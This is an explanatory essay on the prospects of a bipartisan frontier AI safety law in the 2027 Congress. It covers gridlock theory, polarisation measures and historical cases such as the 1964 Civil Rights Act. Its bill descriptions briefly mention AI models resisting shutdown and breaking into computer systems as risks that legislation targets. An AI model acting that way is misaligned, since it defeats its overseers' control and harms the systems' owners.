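# When could a frontier AI safety law pass Congress with votes from both parties?

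## What does it take for Congress to pass a frontier AI safety law?

A frontier AI safety law puts binding duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Bills usually define frontier models by the computation used to train them, often more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and some add a revenue test to exempt small developers. As of 4 December 2026, Congress has passed no such law. Several states have their own, and in September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety audits with President Donald Trump.

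The current bills overlap considerably. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules among the leading proposals. A developer would write a safety plan, let outside auditors examine it, and notify a government agency of incidents such as a model breaking into a computer system without authorisation.

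Giving the government power to stop a model is more contentious. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes several proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would bar the release of "superintelligence", which it defines by abilities such as speeding up AI research and resisting shutdown, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

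Congress would also have to decide how far a federal law should override state laws, which is called preemption. If the federal law sets a floor, states may keep or pass stricter rules, and a developer must still satisfy the strictest state in which it operates. If it sets a ceiling, states may not go further, so the developer follows one set of rules. AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed on which they want.

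### The route of a bill

A bill goes first to one or more committees, according to its subject. Most bills die there, because a chair who dislikes a bill can leave it off the agenda. AI has no committee of its own and touches commerce, science, homeland security, defence and the courts, so several chairs can claim a safety bill and each can slow it down. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a fight over jurisdiction before the new Congress has met. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of the two chambers, but he lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

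A bill needs a simple majority to pass the House, which is 218 votes when all 435 members vote. The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but only after debate ends, and under the Senate's Rule XXII it takes 60 senators to end it. The vote to end debate is called cloture, and prolonging debate to delay a bill is called a filibuster. Forty-one senators who oppose cloture can therefore block a bill that the other 59 support.

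Budget bills can avoid the filibuster and pass the Senate by simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, but its rules limit it to taxes, spending and debt, so duties on AI developers would be unlikely to qualify. A majority of senators could also abolish the filibuster for ordinary bills, as earlier majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. In either case, once both chambers have passed the same text, the president can still sign or veto it. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the veto.

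Sponsors can also attach their measure to a must-pass bill such as the defence authorisation, which Congress passes nearly every year. The voting thresholds stay the same, but an opponent has to vote against the whole defence bill to stop the addition. Supporters of tighter limits on AI chip exports were trying this in late 2026, and Lau and colleagues report that both the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and Jeffries voiced support. Whichever route sponsors take, unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so a safety bill from 2025 or 2026 that has not passed by early January 2027 must be reintroduced and start again.

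### Why a majority is often not enough

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel built the standard model of how these thresholds block legislation. In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (1996), he argued that supermajority rules predictably cause gridlock, even under unified government. Many commentators had blamed divided government, in which one party holds the White House and the other holds at least one chamber. Krehbiel's later book, *Pivotal Politics*, gave the theory its name. He holds that the decisive vote on a bill is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, and that the member who casts it is the pivotal member.

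The model places all legislators on a line from left to right by the policy each most prefers on an issue. Each prefers outcomes closer to that ideal point. Existing policy, the status quo, is on the same line. In Magazinnik's MIT lecture course, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, the median legislator moves first, either proposing a bill or accepting the status quo. If there is a bill, the member who is pivotal for the filibuster decides whether to allow cloture. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can try to override a veto.

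Some invented numbers show how it works. Let 0 stand for no federal duties on AI developers and 10 for a complete halt to development. The status quo, q, is 0. Suppose the median senator would like a 6, while the sixtieth senator, counting from the strict end, would like a 2. Call that senator's ideal point v. The sixtieth senator will accept a bill b only if it lies at least as close to v as the status quo does:

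|b − v| ≤ |q − v|

With v at 2 and q at 0, any bill up to 4 qualifies, so the majority that wanted a 6 can get at most a 4. If the sixtieth senator's ideal point were 0, no bill would pass, however strongly the other 59 senators wanted one.

Now suppose an earlier Congress had already enacted a law at 3, and the forty-first senator from the strict end would like a 7. The median still wants stricter rules, but the sixtieth senator would rather loosen them and blocks any tightening. The 41 strictest senators block any loosening, so policy stays at 3. The range where this happens, here from 2 to 7, is the gridlock interval, and no bill can move a status quo inside it.

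A veto widens the interval, because a president needs only 34 senators to sustain one. In David Brady and Craig Volden's example of a conservative president, in *Revolving Gridlock*, the interval runs from the forty-first senator, counting from the left, to the sixty-seventh. But if the president is closer to the centre than the sixty-seventh senator, the bill only has to satisfy the president.

Their running example is the minimum wage. In 1977 Congress voted to raise it in steps from $2.30 to $3.35 an hour. The last step came in 1981, and the wage stayed there for the rest of the decade. Liberals lacked the votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto by Ronald Reagan, while conservatives lacked the votes to cut the wage. In September 1988 a bill to add $1.20 won 53 votes for cloture, seven short of the 60 it needed. Meanwhile, inflation was reducing what $3.35 could buy. By 1989 the real wage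 had fallen so far that it was outside the gridlock interval, and Congress passed an increase under a Republican president, George H. W. Bush.

Something similar could happen with AI. The absence of federal duties is also a status quo that drifts, since having no rules for a weak model is in effect a different policy from having no rules for one that can carry out cyberattacks, even if the law hasn't changed. It also sits at one end of the line. Magazinnik infers that a moderate status quo is hard to move, while an extreme one allows a large shift once the pivotal member is willing to move at all. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, say the pivotal politics model's core prediction is that fewer laws pass when the gridlock interval is wider, and they treat that prediction as unsettled.

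### The numbers for January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. They will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, counting the independents who caucus with them. Their ninth and last Senate gain was in Alaska, according to the AP report carried in KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*. On 3 December, a recount in Minnesota gave Democrats a 260th House seat, against 173 for Republicans (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Two Louisiana House seats remain open until runoffs on 12 December. Each runoff is between a Democrat and a Republican, and Republicans are the favourites in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*.

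If every member votes and no Democrat defects, the sums come out as follows. The last column assumes that Republicans win both Louisiana seats.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of all Republicans in the chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 260 | 0 | 0% |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Senate override | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| House override | 290 | 260 | 30 | 17% |

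Based on the 259 seats that The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reported in November, Democrats needed 31 Republican votes to override a veto in the House. Two Democratic wins in Louisiana would lower that to 28. Absences can also reduce the number of votes needed for an override, which takes two-thirds of the members voting, but cloture takes 60 senators regardless of how many vote.

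Jeffries could lose 42 of his own members and still pass a bill through the House. The Senate is harder, both for cloture and for overriding a veto. Cloture would take four Republican votes, which is within reach on many subjects. Overriding a veto would take eleven, a quarter of the party's senators. A veto is a real possibility, since Trump said on the eve of the election that he would become "Mr. Veto", though NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) also quotes him as expecting to make deals at some point.

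Bipartisan passage here means final passage in both chambers with votes from a substantial share of each party. Overriding a veto would require something close to that, but cloture alone would not. Few people would call a bill strongly bipartisan if it cleared cloture with exactly four Republican votes and the president then signed it.

### What a single line leaves out

Magazinnik lists the model's simplifications: it has no parties, interest groups, or local spending to hand out, it has only one dimension of ideology, and it assumes an open floor, where any member's amendment can get a vote. Several of these simplifications matter for AI.

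The single dimension is probably the worst fit. A senator can want strict duties on developers and also want California to keep its own rules, while a colleague wants the same duties but no state rules at all. They agree on strictness but would vote differently on a bill that contains a ceiling on state rules. Sponsors are already split this way. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only weaker state laws, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on.

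The usual ordering of members from liberal to conservative also doesn't identify the pivotal votes on AI. Josh Hawley is a conservative Republican on most subjects, yet he and the Democrat Chris Murphy are sponsoring a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. The Republican senator who is eleventh most open to a safety law may therefore not be the eleventh most moderate. Democrats may not vote together either. Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, while some Democrats want audits. Each Democrat who rejects a compromise as too weak or too strong raises the number of Republican votes needed by one.

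Members of Congress also bargain across issues, which a model with one line can't represent. In the 1988 filibuster, the Republican senators Bob Dole and Orrin Hatch opposed the wage increase on its merits, but they also had 25 of Reagan's judicial nominees waiting for Senate consideration. According to *Revolving Gridlock*, the two senators meant to hold up the wage bill until the Senate dealt with the nominees. Party leaders also complicate the model, since a Speaker or a committee chair can keep a bill from reaching the pivotal member who would have voted for it.

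### Explanations, and how to test them

The arithmetic shows how many Republican votes a law would need. It does not explain why those members would supply them. There are three main explanations of how far-reaching laws have won such votes, and one rival to all of them:

- **Elite depolarisation.** Officeholders, party leaders, donors and commentators on the two sides move closer together, either in general or on the issue at hand, until the pivotal members want much the same thing as the majority.
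- **Transformational leadership.** A leader changes what followers want, in the sense that the historian James MacGregor Burns gave the term, where an ordinary leader would trade favours for their support.
- **Coalition bargaining.** Sponsors buy the missing votes by changing the bill, compensating those who would lose by it, or joining it to something its opponents want.
- **Disasters.** A visible catastrophe makes the status quo indefensible, and Congress acts whatever the state of the parties, the leadership or the bargaining.

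In the model, depolarisation and leadership move the ideal points of pivotal members. Bargaining changes what those members are offered without moving their ideal points. A disaster changes how bad the status quo looks to everyone on the policy line.

Legislative histories can test these claims if it is clear whether each one describes a necessary condition, without which a law does not pass, or a sufficient condition, which guarantees passage. Most bills need sixty Senate votes for cloture, but those votes never guarantee passage because the president can still veto the bill. A single major law that passed while the parties were hostile and polarised would refute the claim that depolarisation is necessary. A bill that failed despite having a great leader would refute the claim that such a leader is sufficient.

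A study of successful bills can't show how often bills with the same features failed. Every famous statute seems to have had a tireless champion, but so did many bills that failed. Edwards, Barrett and Peake argue in *The Legislative Impact of Divided Government* that the best way to test whether divided government causes gridlock is to examine potentially important bills that Congress seriously considered but didn't pass, under both divided and unified government. Limiting the test to seriously considered bills matters because members introduce thousands of bills each Congress with no expectation of passing them, and counting those as failures would hide any pattern.

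Evidence that a bill passed because of convergence, persuasion or a bargain has to come from before the final vote. Calling a leader transformational because the bill passed, or saying the parties had converged because both voted yes, infers the cause from the result, so no result could disprove the explanation. Any test of whether disasters lead to laws must also include catastrophes of similar size after which Congress did nothing, and bills that were already close to passing before the disaster.

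## Do the parties have to become less polarised before major laws can pass?

Supporters of a frontier AI safety law may not have to wait for the parties to move closer together, which could take a long time. Congress passed an infrastructure law in 2021 and a semiconductor law in 2022, both with Republican and Democratic votes, when it was almost as divided as in October 2025. In that month, congressional Democrats and Republicans were further apart than at any time in the previous 80 years, according to Capital News Service's *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new but statistically its members disagree more* (2025).

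### Measuring the distance

The standard measure of polarisation in Congress is DW-NOMINATE, a set of scores that grew out of work by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal in the early 1980s. It uses only roll-call votes, in which each member's choice is recorded, to place every member on a line from -1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). A second dimension covers issues that cut across the parties, such as civil rights in the mid-twentieth century, but most studies of polarisation use only the first.

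Everson, Valelly and Wiseman explain the idea in *NOMINATE and American Political History* with a legislature of three members and two votes. Member A votes yes both times, B votes yes and then no, and C votes no both times. If members choose whichever outcome is closer to what they want, B must sit between A and C. Putting A in the middle would not explain the second vote, when A voted yes and the members on both sides voted no.

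A real chamber has hundreds of members and hundreds of roll calls, and members sometimes vote out of pattern. The full method therefore works with probabilities:

1. Give each member a trial position, and give each roll call two positions, one for the outcome if the measure passes and one for the outcome if it fails.
2. Assume that a member will probably vote for the nearer outcome, with some chance of voting for the other.
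3. Calculate the probability of each vote that members actually cast, and multiply all of them together to get the likelihood, L = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ.
4. Shift the positions slightly in whichever direction raises L, and repeat until no small shift raises it further.

The final positions are the scores. Everson and colleagues compare this to estimating a slot machine's odds from its record. If a gambler wins 10 plays out of 100, the likelihood of that record is p¹⁰(1 − p)⁹⁰, where p is the chance of winning a single play. The likelihood is highest when p is 0.1, so 0.1 is the best estimate.

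Polarisation is the average Republican score minus the average Democratic score. *Polarization in Congress* (Lewis, 2026) puts the House gap at 0.79 in 1879, so wide gaps are not new. The gap was much narrower in the mid-twentieth century. Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014, updated 2022) gives averages of about -0.31 for House Democrats and 0.25 for House Republicans in 1971–72, a gap of 0.56. By 2021–22 the averages were -0.38 and 0.51, a gap of 0.89, and Republicans accounted for most of the change. The Senate gap had passed 0.9 by October 2025, according to Capital News Service.

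The parties in Congress also stopped overlapping ideologically. Pew counted 144 House Republicans in 1971–72 who were less conservative than the most conservative House Democrat. There has been no overlap in the House since 2002 or in the Senate since 2004.

### What the scores miss

Roll calls are a poor sample of what members think, because party leaders have a large say in what gets a vote. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) found that in 2025 a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other on 85.3% of roll calls, up from the previous record of 74.6% in 2023. But of the 577 such votes that Senate Republicans won, 338 were on nominations and 86 were on the budget measures behind that year's tax law. The Senate often votes on cloture for a nominee and then on confirmation, so a single disagreement can count twice.

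NOMINATE excludes any roll call on which the losing side had less than 2.5% of the votes, so a law that nearly everyone supports has no effect on the scores, however important it is.

The scores also can't separate members' beliefs from their leaders' wishes. The R Street Institute objects that NOMINATE treats every vote as ideological, including votes that leaders staged for tactical advantage. Using a model that separates members' preferences from party pressure, Canen and Kendall attribute around 65% of the polarisation in 2018 roll calls to party discipline. If that is roughly right, leaders could close much of the gap on a given bill by letting their members vote as they like.

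Other evidence suggests that the usual estimates understate polarisation. Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis looked at House members who vote against their own party's bills in protest, often because the bills don't go far enough. Standard methods count these votes as signs of moderation, and so rank Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and her allies as fairly moderate Democrats. When Fowler and Lewis allow for protest votes, six of the seven most liberal members come from that group, according to the University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*. Their estimate of polarisation is also higher than the usual ones. I would not take the gap of 0.9 as a precise measurement of disagreement, though hardly anyone disputes that it has grown since the 1970s.

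Comparisons across eras are even less reliable. Bateman, Clinton and Lapinski (2016), in *A House Divided*, test the scores on civil rights. Read literally, the scores imply that John Lewis, the civil rights leader who became a Georgia congressman, would have been less willing in 1877 to let the army protect Black voters than Alexander Stephens, the former vice president of the Confederacy. The scores are misleading here because the policies under debate changed. In 2006 the Senate voted 98–0 and the House 390–33 to renew the Voting Rights Act, so the parties were arguing over a much smaller range of policies than a century earlier. McCarty (2016), in *In Defense of DW-NOMINATE*, accepts many of the criticisms but thinks that careful use of the scores can deal with almost all of them. For legislation, the lesson is that two parties can have very different overall scores and still be close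 together on a particular subject.

### The case that polarisation blocks laws

The best evidence that polarisation stops legislation comes from the political scientist Sarah Binder, who counts failures as well as successes. Binder (2014), in *Polarized We Govern*, uses unsigned *New York Times* editorials to list the issues that Congress was under pressure to address between 1947 and 2012. An issue counts as salient if the paper ran at least four editorials on it during a two-year Congress. She then checks whether Congress and the president acted on it. The gridlock score is the share of issues on which they did not:

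gridlock = issues left unresolved ÷ all issues on the agenda

The score has risen over time and was 71% in 2011–12, tied with 1999–2000 for the highest of the period. Her statistical model links higher gridlock to more polarised parties and to policy differences between the House and Senate. Divided government is also linked to a higher score, but in the full series that effect falls just short of statistical significance.

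Krehbiel's model would predict this, because the gridlock interval widens as the parties move apart. But Binder's scores reflect one newspaper's view of which issues mattered, and they count an issue as resolved even if the law was weak. She codes the 2012 highway bill as a success, although it lasted only two years and left the highway fund's finances unsettled. Because weak laws count as successes, the 71% figure probably understates gridlock.

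Frances Lee's *Insecure Majorities* (2016) explains partisan conflict in Congress more by electoral competition than by ideology. Democrats held the House from 1955 to 1995, and for most of that time Republicans had little hope of winning it, so a Republican who wanted to influence policy had to work with the majority. After Republicans took the Senate in 1980, control of Congress came within reach of both parties. Helping the majority pass a popular law now meant helping it keep power, so the minority did better by refusing and campaigning on the parties' differences. Lee supports this with evidence that party leaders hired more communications staff and forced more votes designed to make the other party look bad.

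Daniel Butler also writes that a party may block a proposal just to deny its opponents the credit, even if it has no objection to the proposal itself. If so, the two parties could agree on the content of an AI safety law and still fail to pass it.

Democrats will hold 260 seats in the House that meets in January 2027. On Lee's account, a majority that large might weaken Republicans' incentive to refuse to cooperate. But Democrats won 257 seats in 2008 and lost control of the House two years later, so Republicans have reason to think they could soon regain it.

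### How often major laws pass anyway

David Mayhew reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Divided We Govern* (1991), finding that Congress passed almost as many important laws under divided government as under unified government. He identified 267 important laws from 1946 to 1990, first from journalists' judgements at the time and then from policy specialists' later assessments. Congress passed an average of 12.8 per two-year term under unified government and 11.7 under divided government.

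Mayhew counted the laws that passed but not the attempts that failed, so his figures give no success rate. He was also testing the effect of divided government, and most of his period predates the widest gaps between the parties. His result shows that a president and Congress from different parties can legislate, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they can do so when the parties are also far apart.

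James Curry and Frances Lee's *The Limits of Party* (2020) covers the polarised period and counts attempts as well as successes. They identified each majority party's priorities from its leaders' opening speeches and the low bill numbers that leaders reserve for their main proposals. Their *Congress as Problem Solver* (2026) extends the data to 312 priorities between 1985 and 2024. Majorities enacted laws on 152 of them (49%). Of those successes, 86% had significant support from the minority party, and in 78% a majority of the minority party voted yes in at least one chamber.

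Most often, in 54% of the successes, the majority party began with a partisan proposal and dropped the contentious parts to win votes. In 33% it sought broad support from the start, and in 8% it traded priorities with the minority. Some laws took more than one route. Curry and Lee find no trend in the mix of these routes since the 1980s.

These figures may overstate how cooperative Congress is. If polarisation killed every bill that lacked minority support, nearly all the laws that passed would still be bipartisan. Senate rules directly block some of those bills. Curry and Lee list seven cases since 2009 in which a majority overrode the minority, and six of them relied on special procedures that avoid the 60-vote threshold. The seventh was the Dodd–Frank financial reform of 2010, which Democrats passed with 59 Senate seats and a few Republican votes.

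Majority parties failed on about half their priorities, and *Nonparty Government*, an earlier paper from the same project, finds that they were no better at enacting their agendas in recent years than in the 1980s. Splits within the majority party account for about half the failures, according to an interview in the Niskanen Center's *2021 will feature closely divided Congress and a new president*.

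Binder's finding that gridlock has risen is compatible with Curry and Lee's steadier record, because Binder's list of issues comes from newspaper editorials and theirs comes from the priorities of majority leaders. Editorial boards can ask for things that no majority leader would try to pass. Leaders choose priorities partly by what can pass, so they may drop the hardest issues before anyone counts them as failures. Measured output also depends on whether one counts the number of laws or their total length. ProMarket reports that Congress passed only 34 laws in 2023, but Curry and Lee note that individual laws have become much longer and that the Congresses of 2019–20 and 2021–22 set records for the total volume of legislation.

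Senate Democrats need four Republican votes for cloture in 2027, but finding four may be nearly as hard as finding fifteen. In the Niskanen Center's *Unified or divided government*, Curry and Lee argue that a majority today will probably find it impossible to bargain for only the minimum number of minority votes. Parties are cohesive enough that a bill tends to attract either a sizeable group from the other side or almost nobody.

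*The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (2023), by Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, uses data from 1973 to 2016 to compare the share of each member's cosponsors who came from the other party with a score for how far the member's bills advanced, weighted towards important bills. Members with a larger share of cosponsors from the other party scored higher, whether they were in the majority or the minority, and the relationship held as Congress polarised. Some of this may be because members who work on uncontroversial problems attract both cosponsors and votes more easily. Cosponsors are still useful evidence because they sign on before the final vote.

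### Clean air in 1970

Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 when the parties still overlapped ideologically. Richard Nixon, a Republican, was president, and Democrats controlled both chambers. In February 1970 Nixon asked Congress for national air quality standards. Edmund Muskie, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on air and water pollution, was a likely opponent in the 1972 presidential election. Muskie was also the main author of the 1967 air quality law, which left most standards to the states. In May a study group organised by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused Muskie of being soft on polluters.

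Muskie responded with a stronger bill than Nixon's. It required carmakers to cut major exhaust pollutants by 90% by the middle of the decade, although they did not yet have the technology. The Senate passed it 73–0. The House had already passed a milder version with one vote against. Nixon's administration objected to the deadline for cars, but he signed the final bill on 31 December, without inviting Muskie to the ceremony.

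The two men were rivals for the presidency, and their rivalry made the law stricter. Lee describes the opposite effect in later Congresses. Some 20 million people had taken part in the first Earth Day that April, and neither party had made opposition to clean air part of its identity. Each man could gain support by proposing stricter rules, and would have hurt himself politically by blocking the other's bill.

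The Senate passed the bill 73–0 in 1970, although its members ranged from very liberal to very conservative. The vote can't be explained by the number of moderates then in Congress, because agreement on this subject extended well beyond the overlap between the parties. Both chambers' votes were also too lopsided to be used in calculating NOMINATE scores.

### Infrastructure and chips

The two more recent laws passed when the parties no longer overlapped. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 paid for roads, bridges, public transport, broadband and the electricity grid. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidised semiconductor factories in the United States and authorised more spending on research. At the time, Joe Biden was president, Democrats had a narrow House majority, and the Senate was split 50–50. The table counts independents with the Democrats and leaves out members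 who did not vote yes or no.

| Vote | Democrats, yes–no | Republicans, yes–no | Share of Republicans voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, Senate | 50–0 | 19–30 | 39% |
| Infrastructure, House | 215–6 | 13–200 | 6% |
| CHIPS, Senate | 47–1 | 17–32 | 35% |
| CHIPS, House | 219–0 | 24–187 | 11% |

Democrats needed ten Republican senators for cloture on each bill, and 19 and 17 Republicans voted for final passage. That fits Curry and Lee's view that minority-party votes come in groups. Donald Trump had urged Republicans to reject the infrastructure bill, but Mitch McConnell, the party's Senate leader, voted for it.

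The House votes were much less bipartisan. Curry and Lee cite both laws as examples of consensus-building, yet the infrastructure law won only 6% of House Republicans, below the 10% threshold Curry and Lee use elsewhere for meaningful minority support. That was enough because the president signed the bill. Overriding a veto in 2027 would take about 17% of House Republicans, more than either law attracted, and they would have to defy a president of their own party, which Republicans did not have to do in 2021 and 2022.

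Both laws also mainly provided funding. A frontier AI safety law would impose duties on an industry, which is usually harder, and Dodd–Frank, which also did that, is a less encouraging precedent. But polarised Congresses have passed regulation too. In 2016 Congress overhauled the law on toxic chemicals and required the Environmental Protection Agency to review the safety of chemicals already on the market. The House passed the bill 403–12, and the Senate agreed without a roll call.

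### One issue at a time

The parties therefore do not have to become less polarised overall before a major law can pass. Lower polarisation probably makes laws easier to pass on all issues, as Binder's model suggests, but Congress passed the laws of 2016, 2021 and 2022 without it.

Agreement on the particular issue explains more about whether a major law passes than the overall distance between the parties does. Binder's figures for 2001–02 cover a single Congress, so the members were largely the same for every issue, and so was the distance between the parties. Congress acted on all eight salient issues that arose from the attacks of 11 September 2001, but deadlocked on just under half of the other salient issues.

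Congress can sometimes pass a bipartisan law even on a strongly partisan subject. After Trump tried to overturn the 2020 election, Congress rewrote the rules for counting electoral votes. A broader House bill won hardly any Republican votes, but senators from both parties limited their bill to the counting rules, and that bill passed in December 2022 as part of a spending package. Republicans only needed a text they could support without appearing to condemn Trump.

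A bill can also fail when the parties have not divided over it. In Binder's data, issues that drew a single editorial in a Congress ended in deadlock about 54% of the time, compared with 43% for those that drew five or more. She suggests this is because minor issues have few champions. An AI safety bill could have sponsors from both parties and still fail because no leader is willing to spend time on it.

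An issue can also become partisan very quickly. In June 2022 McConnell threatened to block the CHIPS bill if Democrats went ahead with a separate climate and tax bill that Republicans opposed. By late July the climate bill looked dead, and 17 Republican senators voted for CHIPS. A few hours later Democratic leaders announced that they had revived the climate bill. House Republican leaders then told their members to vote against CHIPS, and the next day 187 of them did, though the CHIPS bill had not changed.

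## Can a single leader carry a far-reaching law through?

House Republican leaders got 187 of their members to vote against the CHIPS bill at a day's notice, so leaders can move votes. Persuading members to pass a far-reaching law they have resisted is much harder, and presidents rarely manage it. Lyndon Johnson, the usual counterexample, did help pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but the Senate could not have ended the filibuster without Republican votes, and other people won most of those.

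### Transforming and transactional leaders

James MacGregor Burns, a biographer of Franklin Roosevelt, distinguished two kinds of leadership in *Leadership* (1978). A transactional leader exchanges one thing for another, such as a dam in a senator's state for the senator's vote. The two sides share no lasting purpose and may go their separate ways afterwards, Burns writes in passages reproduced in Life and Leadership. In what Burns called transforming leadership (most later writers say "transformational"), "leaders and followers raise one another to higher levels of motivation and morality", and their separate purposes merge.

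In Burns's theory, leaders and followers influence each other, so a movement can transform a president. Burns also made success part of his definition of leadership. As MBRSG's *Leadership, James MacGregor Burns, 1978* summarises him, leadership does not exist unless it makes a difference, so any test of the theory would exclude a president whose bill failed.

A transformational leader can be credited with a law's passage only if the members who decided the outcome opposed the policy beforehand and came to favour it because of the leader, rather than because of events, pressure from home or a change in the bill. The clearest sign would be a senator who switches sides on an unchanged bill and still supports the policy years later. A senator who switches after winning an amendment may not have changed his views.

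### From Birmingham to the House vote

Most of the House supported some civil rights legislation before Kennedy or Johnson became president. In March 1960 it voted 295–124 for an amendment by William McCulloch, an Ohio Republican, and Emanuel Celler, a New York Democrat. According to Voteview's *Key Vote 86th Congress*, the amendment provided for court-appointed referees to help Black citizens register to vote where a court had found a pattern of discrimination.

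The Senate was the obstacle to civil rights bills because southern Democrats filibustered them and ending a filibuster took a two-thirds vote. Eleven attempts to end one failed between 1938 and 1962, and seven of them did not get even a simple majority, according to a 1964 account in the Civil Rights Movement Archive.

In February 1963 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for a modest bill, mostly about voting. That spring Martin Luther King Jr. and local activists led protests against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. Police turned dogs and fire hoses on the marchers, many of them children, and television showed the pictures across the country. On 11 June Kennedy called on Congress to guarantee everyone service in hotels, restaurants, theatres and shops, and eight days later he sent it a much broader bill. The movement had changed the president's position, which fits Burns's idea that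 followers can raise their leaders.

Many civil rights organisations still thought the bill too weak, according to UCLA's *House passes the Civil Rights Act in 1964* (2010). The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Celler, with McCulloch as its senior Republican. In July Burke Marshall, who ran the Justice Department's civil rights division, flew to McCulloch's home town of Piqua, Ohio, to ask for his support. McCulloch had seen the Senate weaken earlier civil rights bills after House Republicans had taken the political risk of voting for them. He wanted a promise that the administration would not trade away the House bill in the Senate, and public credit for Republicans. Marshall agreed to both. *Delivering on a Dream*, an account by the House's historians, argues that the bill would have been impossible without members like McCulloch.

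In the autumn a subcommittee under Celler produced a bill stronger than McCulloch would accept, and Kennedy had to help negotiate a compromise. The compromise kept a section against employment discrimination, which the administration's draft had left out. The committee formally reported the bill on 20 November, two days before Kennedy's assassination.

Howard Smith, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the House Rules Committee, refused to schedule the civil rights bill. Johnson told a joint session of Congress that passing it would honour Kennedy's memory. He also backed a discharge petition, which takes a bill away from a committee if a majority of the House signs the petition. Republicans on Smith's own committee were losing patience, and Smith gave way in January. The House passed the bill on 10 February 1964.

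### The Senate filibuster

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, put the 1964 civil rights bill straight on the Senate's calendar to bypass the Judiciary Committee, whose chair, James Eastland of Mississippi, opposed civil rights laws. Southern senators began to filibuster on 9 March. Ending the filibuster would take 67 votes if every senator voted. Democrats held 67 seats, but about a third of their senators came from the South.

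Hubert Humphrey, who managed the bill on the floor, therefore needed Everett Dirksen, the Republican minority leader. The U.S. Senate's *Landmark Legislation* describes Dirksen as a longtime supporter of civil rights who objected to certain provisions. The two men redrafted those provisions, and Mansfield and Dirksen submitted the result as a substitute bill on 26 May. It gave local agencies more authority to settle complaints about jobs and public places. The Attorney General could sue in those areas only over a pattern or practice of discrimination, and individuals would bring their own suits.

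That did not satisfy all of Dirksen's colleagues. Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa, who claimed the support of 17 to 20 Republicans, wanted votes on three amendments before cloture, and the leaders delayed the cloture vote by a day to allow them. Hickenlooper denied that this was a deal, but Karl Mundt of South Dakota told reporters that the group had the controlling votes and had insisted on the amendments before it would consider cloture. The Senate adopted one amendment, 51–48, which gave defendants a right to a jury trial in most criminal contempt cases under the act, and rejected the other two.

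The Senate voted for cloture on 10 June, after 57 days of debate. The table shows votes by party and region, using figures from the Civil Rights Movement Archive. The South here means the eleven former Confederate states plus Kentucky and Oklahoma.

| Vote in 1964 | Southern Democrats, yes–no | Other Democrats, yes–no | Republicans, yes–no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House passage, 10 February | 11–92 | 141–4 | 138–34 | 290–130 |
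| Senate cloture, 10 June | 3–20 | 41–3 | 27–6 | 71–29 |
| Senate passage, 19 June | 3–20 | 43–1 | 27–6 | 73–27 |

Region divided Congress far more than party did. In the House, 97% of Democrats from outside the South voted for the bill, compared with 11% of Southern Democrats. Celler and McCulloch advised the House to accept the Senate's version because a conference between the chambers could have led to another filibuster. The House did so on 2 July by 289–126, and Johnson signed the act that day.

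### What Johnson changed

Johnson faced the same Congress as Kennedy, so new members do not explain why the civil rights bill started moving. He contributed mainly by keeping civil rights at the top of the agenda and refusing to give up the bill's main sections. He also got Kennedy's tax cut through the Senate before the civil rights debate began, so southern senators could not block it to force concessions on civil rights. McCulloch's terms depended on a president who would stand by the House bill, and Johnson largely did.

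Johnson's influence on individual senators is harder to establish. On 2 June he said that lining up votes for cloture was a job for the Senate's leaders, "not for me", but he had talked to a few Democrats. Speculation at the time centred on Ralph Yarborough, Howard Cannon, Alan Bible, Carl Hayden and Howard Edmondson. Only Yarborough, Cannon and Edmondson voted for cloture. Even if Johnson won over all three, cloture would have passed 68–32 without their votes. This could understate his role, because some senators may have voted yes only once they could see that the motion would pass. Hayden was also ready to help if the leaders needed his vote.

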